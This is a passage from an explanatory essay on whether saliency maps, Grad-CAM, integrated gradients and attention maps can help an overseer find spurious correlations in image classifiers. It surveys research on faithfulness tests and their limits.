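*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes experiments of this kind. The researchers trained some models to rely on a signal that they had planted and compared them with normal models. They used three measures:

- Known signal: for images that contain the signal, do the explanations from a model that relies on it match the correct explanation?
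- False alarm: for the same images, do the explanations from a normal model look like those from a model that relies on the signal?
- Cause for concern: for images without the signal, do the explanations from the two models differ?

The false-alarm measure is closest to the 0.4 in the example. The cause-for-concern measure simulates the position of an overseer who doesn't know which signal to look for and has no image containing it. As its title indicates, the paper suggests that she is unlikely to detect the signal.

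*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle says that some explanations may be effective for this purpose. It reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about such a dependence, even when nobody knows the signal in advance. Both papers could be right, since a calculation over many maps can detect differences that a person looking at a few would miss. The overseer's gain of 0.17 bits also depends on her already knowing to look at the marker.

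Probabilities estimated from planted models are imprecise when the groups are small. With 100 classifiers in a group, a count of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 50 per cent. A planted dependence may also be stronger than one that arises by accident, and so easier to see. The researcher chose how many classifiers to spoil, so the overseer has to get the starting probability of 0.3 from records of earlier audits or her own judgement.

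She may learn little more from the same classifier's maps of ten X-rays than from the first map alone. Two highlighted markers would raise the probability to 0.68 if the maps were independent, but a method that highlights one marker because of its sharp edges will probably highlight the next one too.

### Floridi's measure of relevance

A display can also be very informative about a question nobody needs answered. Floridi (2007), in *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*, sets out to measure how relevant a piece of information is to a person.

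He begins with a simple rule, on which information is relevant to someone if she asks a question and the information answers it. "The train to London leaves at 13.15" is relevant to Mary if she asked when it leaves. To allow for degrees, he multiplies two probabilities:

relevance = P(she asks the question) × P(the information answers it adequately).

An adequate answer is both accurate and precise. But the product is close to zero whenever she is unlikely to ask, and people often fail to ask about the things that matter most to them. Floridi therefore considers whether she would ask if she knew more. She can't know the answer itself, because then she would have no reason to ask. It is enough that she knows there may be something new to find out, as if someone had handed her a sealed envelope. His final version is:

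relevance = P(she would ask if she knew that there might be news) × P(the information answers adequately).

If she is certain to ask anyway, only the second factor counts. In Floridi's example, Mary has lost her job and doesn't know it yet, but her friend Peter does. He should at least tell her that something may have happened, even if she hasn't asked.

Floridi also works through an example with made-up values. The probability that news is available is 0.9. Mary asks with a probability of 0.9 if there is news and 0.1 if there isn't, so the overall probability that she asks is 0.82. The probability that the answer is adequate is 0.8. Multiplying 0.82 by 0.8 gives 0.656, but Floridi gets 0.6868 because he also gives a little credit when only one of these two conditions holds. He admits that finding the right starting probabilities for a real case is hard.

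On this account, the company can't excuse itself by saying the overseer asked only for a heatmap. Any results it has for X-rays without markers are highly relevant to her, because she would ask for them if she knew they might exist.

False content is irrelevant to the person who asked, but it can help someone who is assessing its source. If a student answers "Napoleon" when asked who fought at Thermopylae, the questioner learns nothing about the battle, but a teacher can use the answer to assess the student. Similarly, a marker that lights up for no good reason misinforms the overseer about the classifier, but it helps the researcher with the planted models judge how far to trust the heatmap program.

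*Relevant Information and Relevant Questions* (Allo, 2014) identifies several problems with Floridi's analysis and proposes an improvement. One problem is that the letters in Floridi's basic formula could stand either for one fixed question and answer or for any of many. Allo's revised formula makes clear that they range over many. This is necessary for heatmaps because one heatmap bears on many questions and is more useful for answering some than others.

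When there are several questions, someone has to decide how to combine them. Whether the score depends on the marker is a sub-question of which regions it depends on, since anyone who can answer the second can also answer the first. According to *Relevant Information and Relevant Questions*, information is always at least as relevant as any of its parts, but a question can be worse than one of its sub-questions. The overseer may therefore do better to ask only about the marker, even though a full answer about every region would be more useful to her. It is also difficult to add up the relevance of pieces of information that depend on one another, such as two heatmaps from closely related methods.

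Allo also distinguishes needing to ask the right questions from being able to ask them, and suspects that Floridi's use of probabilities assumes an ideally rational person. This is a serious limitation for oversight because an overseer who has never heard that hospitals mark their X-rays differently may not ask about markers, even after the company tells her it has new results.

### Plausible and faithful displays

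A heatmap is plausible if it matches what a person expects a good model to use. It is faithful if the conclusions the person draws from it about the model agree with the results of interventions on that model. For example, a radiologist expects a pneumonia classifier to use the lungs. If the classifier actually uses a marker on the X-ray, a heatmap that highlights the lungs will look right to her but mislead her, and a faithful heatmap will look wrong.

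A doctor can't tell by eye whether a heatmap reflects how the classifier works, because she can compare it only with the X-ray and her own expectations. A hospital that chose the method its doctors found most convincing would tend to reject methods that expose faulty classifiers. *Personalized explanation in machine learning* (2019) describes a similar danger in adapting explanations to their users. The better an explanation fits what the user already believes, the less faithful it may become to the model. Someone who controls the model or the program that draws the display can also deliberately make the display misleading.

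*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, recommends several complementary tests of faithfulness that match the aim of the explanation, and warns against relying on a single picture or score. Tests of a gradient map, for example, should use very small changes to the image. Randomisation tests instead scramble the network's weights and check whether the display changes.

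People can't run such a test until they agree on what would count as failure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) argues that without clear criteria for when an explanation is false, nobody can set a benchmark for correctness. It adds that a wrong explanation could lead people to blame someone who had no part in a mistake.

### Turning a display into a hypothesis

Boge and Mosig want researchers to treat any explanation they build from a heatmap as a scientific hypothesis, which must make predictions that could turn out wrong. They compare this with the history of scurvy. The British navy gave its sailors lemons every day from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures,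 and manufacturers could then produce the vitamin cheaply.

They also warn against "just so stories", a criticism that Gould and Lewontin made of some evolutionary biologists. With enough effort, someone can invent a use for any trait of an animal, and so never be wrong. Someone looking at a heatmap can likewise invent a reason for any bright patch. A hypothesis is testable only if it is precise enough for people to say what would make them reject it.

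Boge and Mosig don't require a single observation to refute a hypothesis outright. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)].

The measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that H has no bearing on E. Evidence excludes a rival if H explains the evidence almost perfectly and the rival would have explained the absence of that evidence almost perfectly. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling on water, a vital force inside them was a possible cause. He then saw the same motion in lifeless particles, which a vital force would not have moved.

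In the example with the marker, the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the marker has an explanatory power of (0.491 − 0.067)/(0.491 + 0.067) = 0.76 for a lit marker. The rival hypothesis, that the classifier doesn't rely on the marker, has an explanatory power of 0.29 for a dark marker. A lit marker can't rule out the rival hypothesis because classifiers that don't rely on the marker produce lit markers too often.

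Boge and Mosig discuss a study by Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022), which Mosig co-authored. The researchers trained a network to recognise bowel cancer in infrared microscope images, using 100 tissue samples with tumours and 100 without. The network first produces an activation map of the tissue and then calculates its answer from that map. During training it received only a label for each sample, with no indication of where the tumour was. The hypothesis was that the bright parts of the map correspond to tumour and associated tissue. A rival hypothesis was that the network simply responds to bright pixels.

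Infrared imaging leaves the tissue intact, so the researchers could stain the same samples with dyes that make tumours visible. This allowed a better test of the map than looking at the infrared images again. A pathologist marked the tumour regions on three stained samples that the network had not seen in training. The researchers compared these regions with the map using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. The score was above 0.5 for each sample, which they considered good agreement.

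The score of 0.5 is modest. The bright areas lay consistently inside the regions that the pathologist had marked, so this score means that the map covered only a third of them. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the difficulty of marking the tissue exactly. It would also have helped to compare the score with that of a map that was bright everywhere, which would score 0.67 if tumour filled half of the sample. Still, the hypothesis could have been proved wrong, because the researchers' map could have highlighted healthy tissue and the staining would have revealed it.

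Boge and Mosig point out that this study improved understanding of the model, not of cancer. They are more critical of Wagner and colleagues' heatmaps for a network that detects a particular genetic type of bowel tumour. The bright regions matched what biologists already knew about such tumours, but researchers had used that knowledge to interpret the regions, so the match was not an independent test.

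In a pharmacology study, Feldmann and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a chemical acts on one target in the body or on two. When they coloured in the atoms that mattered most to the prediction, the caffeine part of some molecules stood out. The classifiers also got almost all the one-target chemicals that contain caffeine wrong, which supports the claim that they relied on caffeine. The researchers then searched the literature and found a separate group of caffeine compounds that act on both targets, which supports a claim about chemistry rather than about the classifiers.

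### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

A hypothesis about a model should also help people predict the model's output. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) say that Grad-CAM produces a measurement, not an explanation. They compare it with the view through a nineteenth-century microscope, which showed a striped, bean-shaped object inside a cell but not its role in producing energy. For them, an explanation is a description in ordinary language that predicts the model's output. It should be open to criticism and hard to vary without losing its predictive power, and its merit should not depend on who proposed it.

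They tested an existing network that estimates how dangerous a bowel tumour is from images of stained tissue. From earlier analyses they put together an explanation, according to which disorderly tumour tissue and tumour cells that invade fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then moved a small window across the tissue so that one feature gradually came into view, and watched the score:

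- Fat cells among tumour cells raised the score, as the explanation predicted, and did so very consistently.
- Healthy glands also raised it, although the explanation predicted a fall.
- Immune cells raised it in the example shown, although many other regions with immune cells had low scores.

The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the glands and the immune cells, but only the change in score showed that the explanation was wrong about them. Moving the window also removes tissue at the opposite edge, so the method isn't a clean intervention.

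To compare whole explanations, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o describe 132 small images. GPT-4o then used each description and an explanation to guess whether the network's score was high or low. The results below are the probability that its guesses rank a high-scoring image above a low-scoring one. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 images | 81 with clearer scores | 29 with extreme scores |
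|---|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The camels are a trivial baseline, since no tissue sample contains one. On all 132 images, the detailed explanation scores only 0.07 higher than this baseline, and each score has a margin of 0.05. It also scores no better than the one-line version, so most of its detail did not improve its score in this test. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o makes mistakes with medical images and that they tested one network on a small set. They also didn't compare scores for explanations written with and without Grad-CAM, which would have shown whether the heatmaps helped.

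*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) also uses language models, but it treats explaining as answering questions and measures how much of the required information an explanation covers. A company could use this to find gaps in what it tells an overseer. But an explanation can answer every question and still be wrong about the model, so the overseer would also need to check the explanation's predictions against the model's behaviour.

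### A procedure for judging a display

An overseer can combine these ideas in five steps:

1. **State the question.** Besides writing it down in advance, she specifies which version of the model and which images it concerns. "Does this classifier rely on the marker in X-rays from the first hospital?" is precise enough to test.
2. **State the rival answers.** The classifier may rely on the marker, on the lungs or on both. It may also recognise the hospital by the brightness of its images. One rival should always be that the display would look like this whatever the model did.
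3. **Predict the display under each answer.** If every answer predicts a bright marker, the heatmap can't help and she needs another test. Planted models can show how often each result occurs.
4. **Check by intervention.** An engineer's tests with altered X-rays provide the second route that commutation requires. They are most useful when the rival answers predict different scores.
5. **Compare with a trivial baseline.** The overseer compares her success in using the display with that of someone who ignores it.

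The last step can give a disappointing result. In the invented example, someone who ignores the heatmaps and always answers that the classifier doesn't rely on the marker is right 70 times in 100. Someone who answers yes whenever the marker is lit and no whenever it is dark is right 27 + 42 = 69 times. The heatmap is more useful for deciding which classifiers to test. If the overseer approves the 45 classifiers with dark markers and has the engineer test the other 55, she will make the right decision about 97 of the 100, with little more than half the testing.

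## Saliency maps

Saliency methods calculate different quantities, so the overseer has to know which method produced her heatmap before she can interpret a red or dark marker.

### Four methods and their questions

In the formulas below, s(x) is the class score of an image x, and xⱼ is the brightness of one pixel.

The plain gradient gives the pixel the score

∂s/∂xⱼ,

which answers the question "How fast would the class score change if this pixel changed very slightly and the others stayed the same?" The result can be positive or negative, but some programs ignore the sign and colour the pixel by size alone.

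Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, needs a second image called the baseline. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe it as an input that represents the absence of a feature. It typically consists of zeros, which often means a black image. The program fades from the baseline to the real image in small steps, averages the pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the pixel's total change. If x̄ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, the score is

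(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα.

The pixels' attributions add up to s(x) − s(x̄), the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and the baseline. Each attribution measures how much of that difference the pixel accounts for when all the pixels change together from the baseline to the image. A pixel with the same value in both images always gets zero, so with a black baseline, a completely black patch of an X-ray gets zero even if the classifier depends on its being black.

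A program makes an occlusion map by repeating the engineer's covered-marker test on one region after another. Each region's score is again s(x) − s(x′), where x′ is the image with that region replaced by a filler, such as grey or a blurred copy. It measures how far the class score falls when only that region is replaced with that filler.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, looks at a layer inside the network. It was designed for convolutional networks, in which a layer searches for the same pattern at every position of the image and records the results in a grid. Each pattern k has its own grid Aᵏ. Grad-CAM first gives every pattern a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the Z cells of its grid:

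wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one pattern is bright lettering, with an activation of 3 in the corner and a weight of 0.2. Another is cloudy texture, with an activation of 1 in the left lung and a weight of 0.5. The corner gets 0.6 and the lung 0.5. If the ribs activate a third pattern at 4 but its weight is −0.1, they get −0.4, which becomes zero.

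A Grad-CAM map shows where a layer found patterns that, averaged over the whole image, raise the class score. Each pattern has one weight for all positions, so if the map highlights lettering in one corner, it would also highlight lettering in the opposite corner, even if the network ignored lettering there. The map is also coarse. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to photographs of hand signs using a 14 by 14 grid. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can pick out the hand but not the edges of single fingers.

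### One function, several answers

A function with a single input is enough to make these methods disagree. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. If x is the brightness of the marker, brightening the marker raises the score only until the brightness reaches 1. In the overseer's X-ray, the brightness is 2.

| Method | Calculation | Score of the marker |
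|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slope at x = 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (2 − 0) × ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | (2 − 1) × 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, filler 0 | f(2) − f(0) = 1 − 0 | 1 |

The ½ in the second row is the average slope between 0 and 2, since the slope is 1 over the first half of that interval and 0 over the second. Grad-CAM isn't in the table because the function has no convolutional layer.

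All four scores are correct. Dimming the marker slightly or to half its brightness would change nothing, but removing it would lower the score by 1. Whether the score depends on the marker has no definite answer until somebody specifies a baseline for comparison. The baseline is therefore part of the question, and of what Floridi calls the question's context. If the company prints an integrated gradients heatmap without naming the baseline, the overseer cannot know which comparison the heatmap shows.

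With one input, integrated gradients and occlusion always agree if the baseline and the filler are the same, but they can differ when there are several inputs. Suppose the first hospital prints two markers, with brightness a and b, and the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). If both markers have a brightness of 1, the score is 1. Covering either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both markers zero. Covering both lowers the score to 0, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each marker 0.5. An overseer who covered one region at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores markers.

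Integrated gradients can also separate the earlier classifiers A (s = 2l + m) and B (s = 1 + 2lm), which the plain gradient and one-at-a-time occlusion could not. If the baseline has clear lungs and no marker, the method gives the lungs and the marker 1 each in A and 0.5 each in B. But the two maps will look the same if the program rescales them.

### Does the map change when the model does?

A heatmap can't help anyone find a fault in a classifier if it would look the same for any classifier. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and making the maps again. They used a network that recognises objects in photographs and smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

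The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues destroyed parts of the network, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same map however much they destroyed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, which is one reason people like them. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

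Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The pixels also kept much of their original ranking by absolute score. With the signs included, however, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the image.

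In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods which fail such tests are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, such as finding its errors, and that judging the maps by eye is a poor way to choose a method.

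Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could have produced the failure. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit simply because there is nothing else to respond to, in which case the two maps should look alike. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to use something that an untrained one would not single out:

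- They cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both were 99 per cent accurate.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. It was right about 77 per cent of the time.

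Guided backpropagation now produced different maps for trained and untrained networks, and in the second and third tasks it highlighted the object that determined the right answer. Yona and Greenfeld showed this with example maps and gave no similarity scores. The examples are enough to refute the claim that the method never responds to the model, but they don't show that anyone should prefer it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass their version.

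How researchers compare the maps also matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test ranks methods very differently from occlusion. In 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation found more important regions than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did, although it had done worse than both in the randomisation test.

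They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that noisy maps do well on the test. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps partly with the structural similarity index, which is close to zero when the pixels of the two maps vary independently. A program that added new random dots to every image would therefore score very well. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

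The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map has to leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. A theorem in the paper considers two groups of units of the same size, one at least ten times as active as the other. With random weights, the chance that both groups raise the next unit's input and the less active group raises it more is at most about 3 per cent. Many networks also have shortcuts that carry information past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 categories still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have overstated how much the network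 had changed.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the test's result depends on how the researcher draws the random weights. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model, but recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check. If the company tells the overseer that its method passes, she learns that the maps depend at least partly on the classifier, but not whether a red marker means that this classifier relies on the marker.

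### What a complete map cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some popular methods can be useless for questions about small or moderate changes to an input. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

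One can see the difficulty with a single input at x = 2 and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(2) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. Three functions for which this difference is 1 behave quite differently near 2:

| Function | Score from a complete method | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | none |
| x/2 | 1 | output rises |
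| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | output falls |

A reader who sees a score of 1 can't tell whether increasing the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Conversely, two functions can be identical near 2 and still get different scores if they differ at the baseline.

The general proof works the same way. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the example and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this range with straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

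Suppose the user looks at the feature's score and then says whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability with which she says yes across all the models for which yes is correct. Her specificity is the lowest probability with which she says no across all the models for which no is correct. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If someone using a saliency map is guaranteed to detect a sensitive model at least 90 per cent of the time, she can't be guaranteed to correctly identify an insensitive one more than 10 per cent of the time. She would have the same guarantees if she ignored the map and called the model sensitive at random 90 per cent of the time.

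This result describes the worst case, and the classifiers that engineers train might be easier to interpret than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied simpler and more typical cases. They proved that, for one very simple family of curves, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and compared the network's real behaviour with the behaviour the scores implied.

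SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods were sometimes much better, but on the images every method was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten of them. The overseer is interested in a marker made up of hundreds of pixels, and a map could be unreliable about each pixel but still informative about the region. However, the theorem also covers groups of features, so she can't assume that the map is informative about the region.

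The plain gradient escapes the theorem because it has no baseline. If the question concerns a small enough change, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient answers it perfectly. For a larger change, their advice is to state the question exactly and run the model many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5 per cent ever moves the output by 1 per cent. Under their formula, n random trials detect this with a probability of

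1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ,

which is already 92 per cent for five trials, with no false alarms. The cost rises steeply with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect at least 90 per cent of the sensitive models.

A user needs so many runs only if she asks about every possible combination of small changes. The overseer asked about a single change, replacing the marker with grey, so the engineer could answer exactly with two runs, one with the marker and one without.

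*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents another negative result, a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, as the marker and the disease are at the first hospital. Two classifiers may perform equally well although one relies more on the marker and the other more on the lungs. A faithful ranking has to differ between them, so it can't be stable, which would mean staying the same for both. The overseer can give up stability, since she wants to know about the one classifier she might use. But if the company retrains its product every month, she can't rely on last month's map.

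### Maps of logical functions

Nobody knows for certain which pixels of a photograph a network used, so its saliency map can't be checked against a known answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) avoided this problem in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* by using networks that compute logical functions. An AND function gives yes if all its inputs are true, an OR function if at least one is, and their version of XOR if exactly one is. They also added inputs that never affect the correct answer. A map fails on a case if any input that the answer requires scores lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. If any one of several inputs would have settled the answer, only one of them has to meet this standard.

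They used 21 collections of such problems, two kinds of network and 14 saliency methods. In all, they trained 404,880 networks, most of them to check what information remained after they had removed the inputs that a map scored low. The main comparison includes only networks that answered every test case correctly. Averaged so that yes and no cases count equally, the failure rates were:

| Method | Cases in which the map missed needed information |
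|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest failure rate of the 14 methods, but it still failed in about one case in four. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller had chosen the way of handling negative scores that gave the fewest failures.

Every method had trouble with XOR. Making one input true changes the answer from no to yes if the other inputs are false, but from yes to no if one of them is already true. A single score per input can't represent an effect that depends on the other inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend giving scores to pairs of inputs as well.

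Their answer key describes which inputs the problem requires, but the network may also respond to others. Its output is a decimal number, which an irrelevant input can shift slightly without ever changing the yes or no, so a map that gives such an input a small score may be accurate. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this but still expect the needed inputs to score higher, which seems reasonable for networks that make no mistakes. The comparison doesn't include random scores, so it is hard to tell how bad 46 per cent is. Grad-CAM may also be poorly suited to this data. It gives a pattern the same weight at every position, which makes sense for a dog that could be anywhere in a photograph, but in these problems each position has its own role.

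### Deletion, insertion and the evaluations of 2026

Researchers now commonly test saliency methods by deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised in 2018. Elisha and colleagues used a form of deletion when they blacked out the brightest pixels in stages. If the map is right, the network's confidence should fall quickly, so a low average confidence is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high average is good.

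*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* is a typical example. On 200 test images, its Grad-CAM maps had an average deletion score of 0.081 and an average insertion score of 0.888, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for pixels in random order. When the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, the maps stopped resembling the hand. They took the deletion and insertion results as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region.

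That conclusion is too strong, because random deletion is a weak baseline. It leaves fragments of the hand visible for a long time, whereas deletion guided by any map that covers the hand removes it at once. A plain outline of the hand might do about as well as Grad-CAM. The results are good evidence that the network needs the hand to recognise the sign, which few people would have doubted, but they provide little evidence about whether the finer differences within the map are right.

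A more basic problem is that deletion produces images unlike any in the network's training data. The network's confidence may fall because of the black squares themselves, whatever they cover. Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this by training a new network on the images with holes, and found that several saliency methods did about as well as random scores. But the new network can learn from the holes themselves. If they form the outline of a hand, it can recognise the sign from the outline. Schwenke and Atzmueller found similar leaks of information even in their logical problems, which have no visual outlines.

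Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the filler matters. They trained a transformer on breast MRI scans to distinguish between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one, and ran the deletion test on 116 scans. They removed patches by painting them black, by painting them white, by using the darkest value in the scan, or by blocking the patch inside the transformer so that it took no part in the calculation. They call this last option attention masking. These are some of the deletion averages, where lower is better:

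| Order of removal | Black patches | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was hardly better than random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. Even the random average was close to one third, the value expected from a network that divided its confidence evenly among three categories. A few black patches probably disrupted the network so much that their position no longer mattered. With attention masking, both methods were clearly better than random.

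In a comparison by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and a method that combines gradients with attention weights took the first two places whichever filler replaced the removed patches, and the differences between these two were within the margin of error. The choice of filler did affect whether the methods could be distinguished from random order at all. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the researcher removes the patches, which is a broader claim than their results support. The classifier was also right only 57 per cent of the time, so the comparison needs repeating on a more accurate one.

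Another of their results bears on Rudin's complaint that maps for different categories look alike. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three categories, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random score of 0.512. Some of the change could come from the averaging procedure, which also ignored the sign of the gradients. Still, the maps for the separate categories must have differed in ways that mattered to the network's output.

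Other recent papers apply the same tests to new kinds of model. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to a model that gives written answers to questions about images, using 1,000 images from each of three collections. It reports that its maps are as good as or better than those of earlier methods, including Grad-CAM. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a program to produce the ranking of pixels directly. A program can learn to do well on one test without becoming more faithful in other respects, so the paper also reports results on different measures to show that the gains are not a product of its training goal.

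Researchers still don't agree on one measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide an output among its inputs, lists several measures that are not equivalent. Some measure how much the output falls when the top features are removed, and others measure the output when only those features are kept. Another checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Integrated gradients passes this check by construction, including for all three functions that can't be distinguished by their score of 1.

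A method's rank therefore depends on the test. Grad-CAM was among the best on breast scans but tenth of 14 on logical functions. Integrated gradients came first on logical functions but performed close to guessing on changes to single pixels. The company can't vouch for its heatmaps by citing a method's general reputation. It would have to test the method on its own classifier, using X-rays like the overseer's and stating which filler it used.

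## Attention maps

Suppose the company replaces its classifier with an image transformer and shows the overseer an attention map. She no longer has to ask about a baseline or a filler, because the program copies the attention weights from the transformer's calculation. But she still wants to know whether the pneumonia score depends on the marker, and the answer depends on how the transformer uses those weights.

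### From queries to weights

A head starts with a vector, or row of numbers, for every item. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set out what it does next. Using three grids of numbers that training has fixed, it turns each item's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update item i, it then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the query of i by the key of each item j, number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the key's length. The result is a matching score eᵢⱼ.
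2. It converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ). The weights are all positive and add up to one.
3. It adds up the value vectors in these proportions, so the output is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Here vⱼ includes a last multiplication that the head applies to every value in the same way.

Suppose the classification token's query gets a score of 2 with the marker, 1 with the left lung and 0 with the right lung. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same weights. A weight of 0.67 therefore means the marker matched the query better than the lungs did, but it could still be a poor match.

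### Large weights that add little

An attention map shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. If the marker has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output. A lung patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The lung patch adds more than five times as much, although the marker is nine times as strong on the map.

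Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether this happens in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Each passage included separator tokens, which mark the end of a paragraph and have no content of their own. Clark and colleagues had already found that BERT gives these tokens very large weights, and that changing the weights makes no difference to its word predictions. They suggested that a head gives separator tokens large weights when it has no useful information to add. The weights must add up to one, so the head can't set them all to zero.

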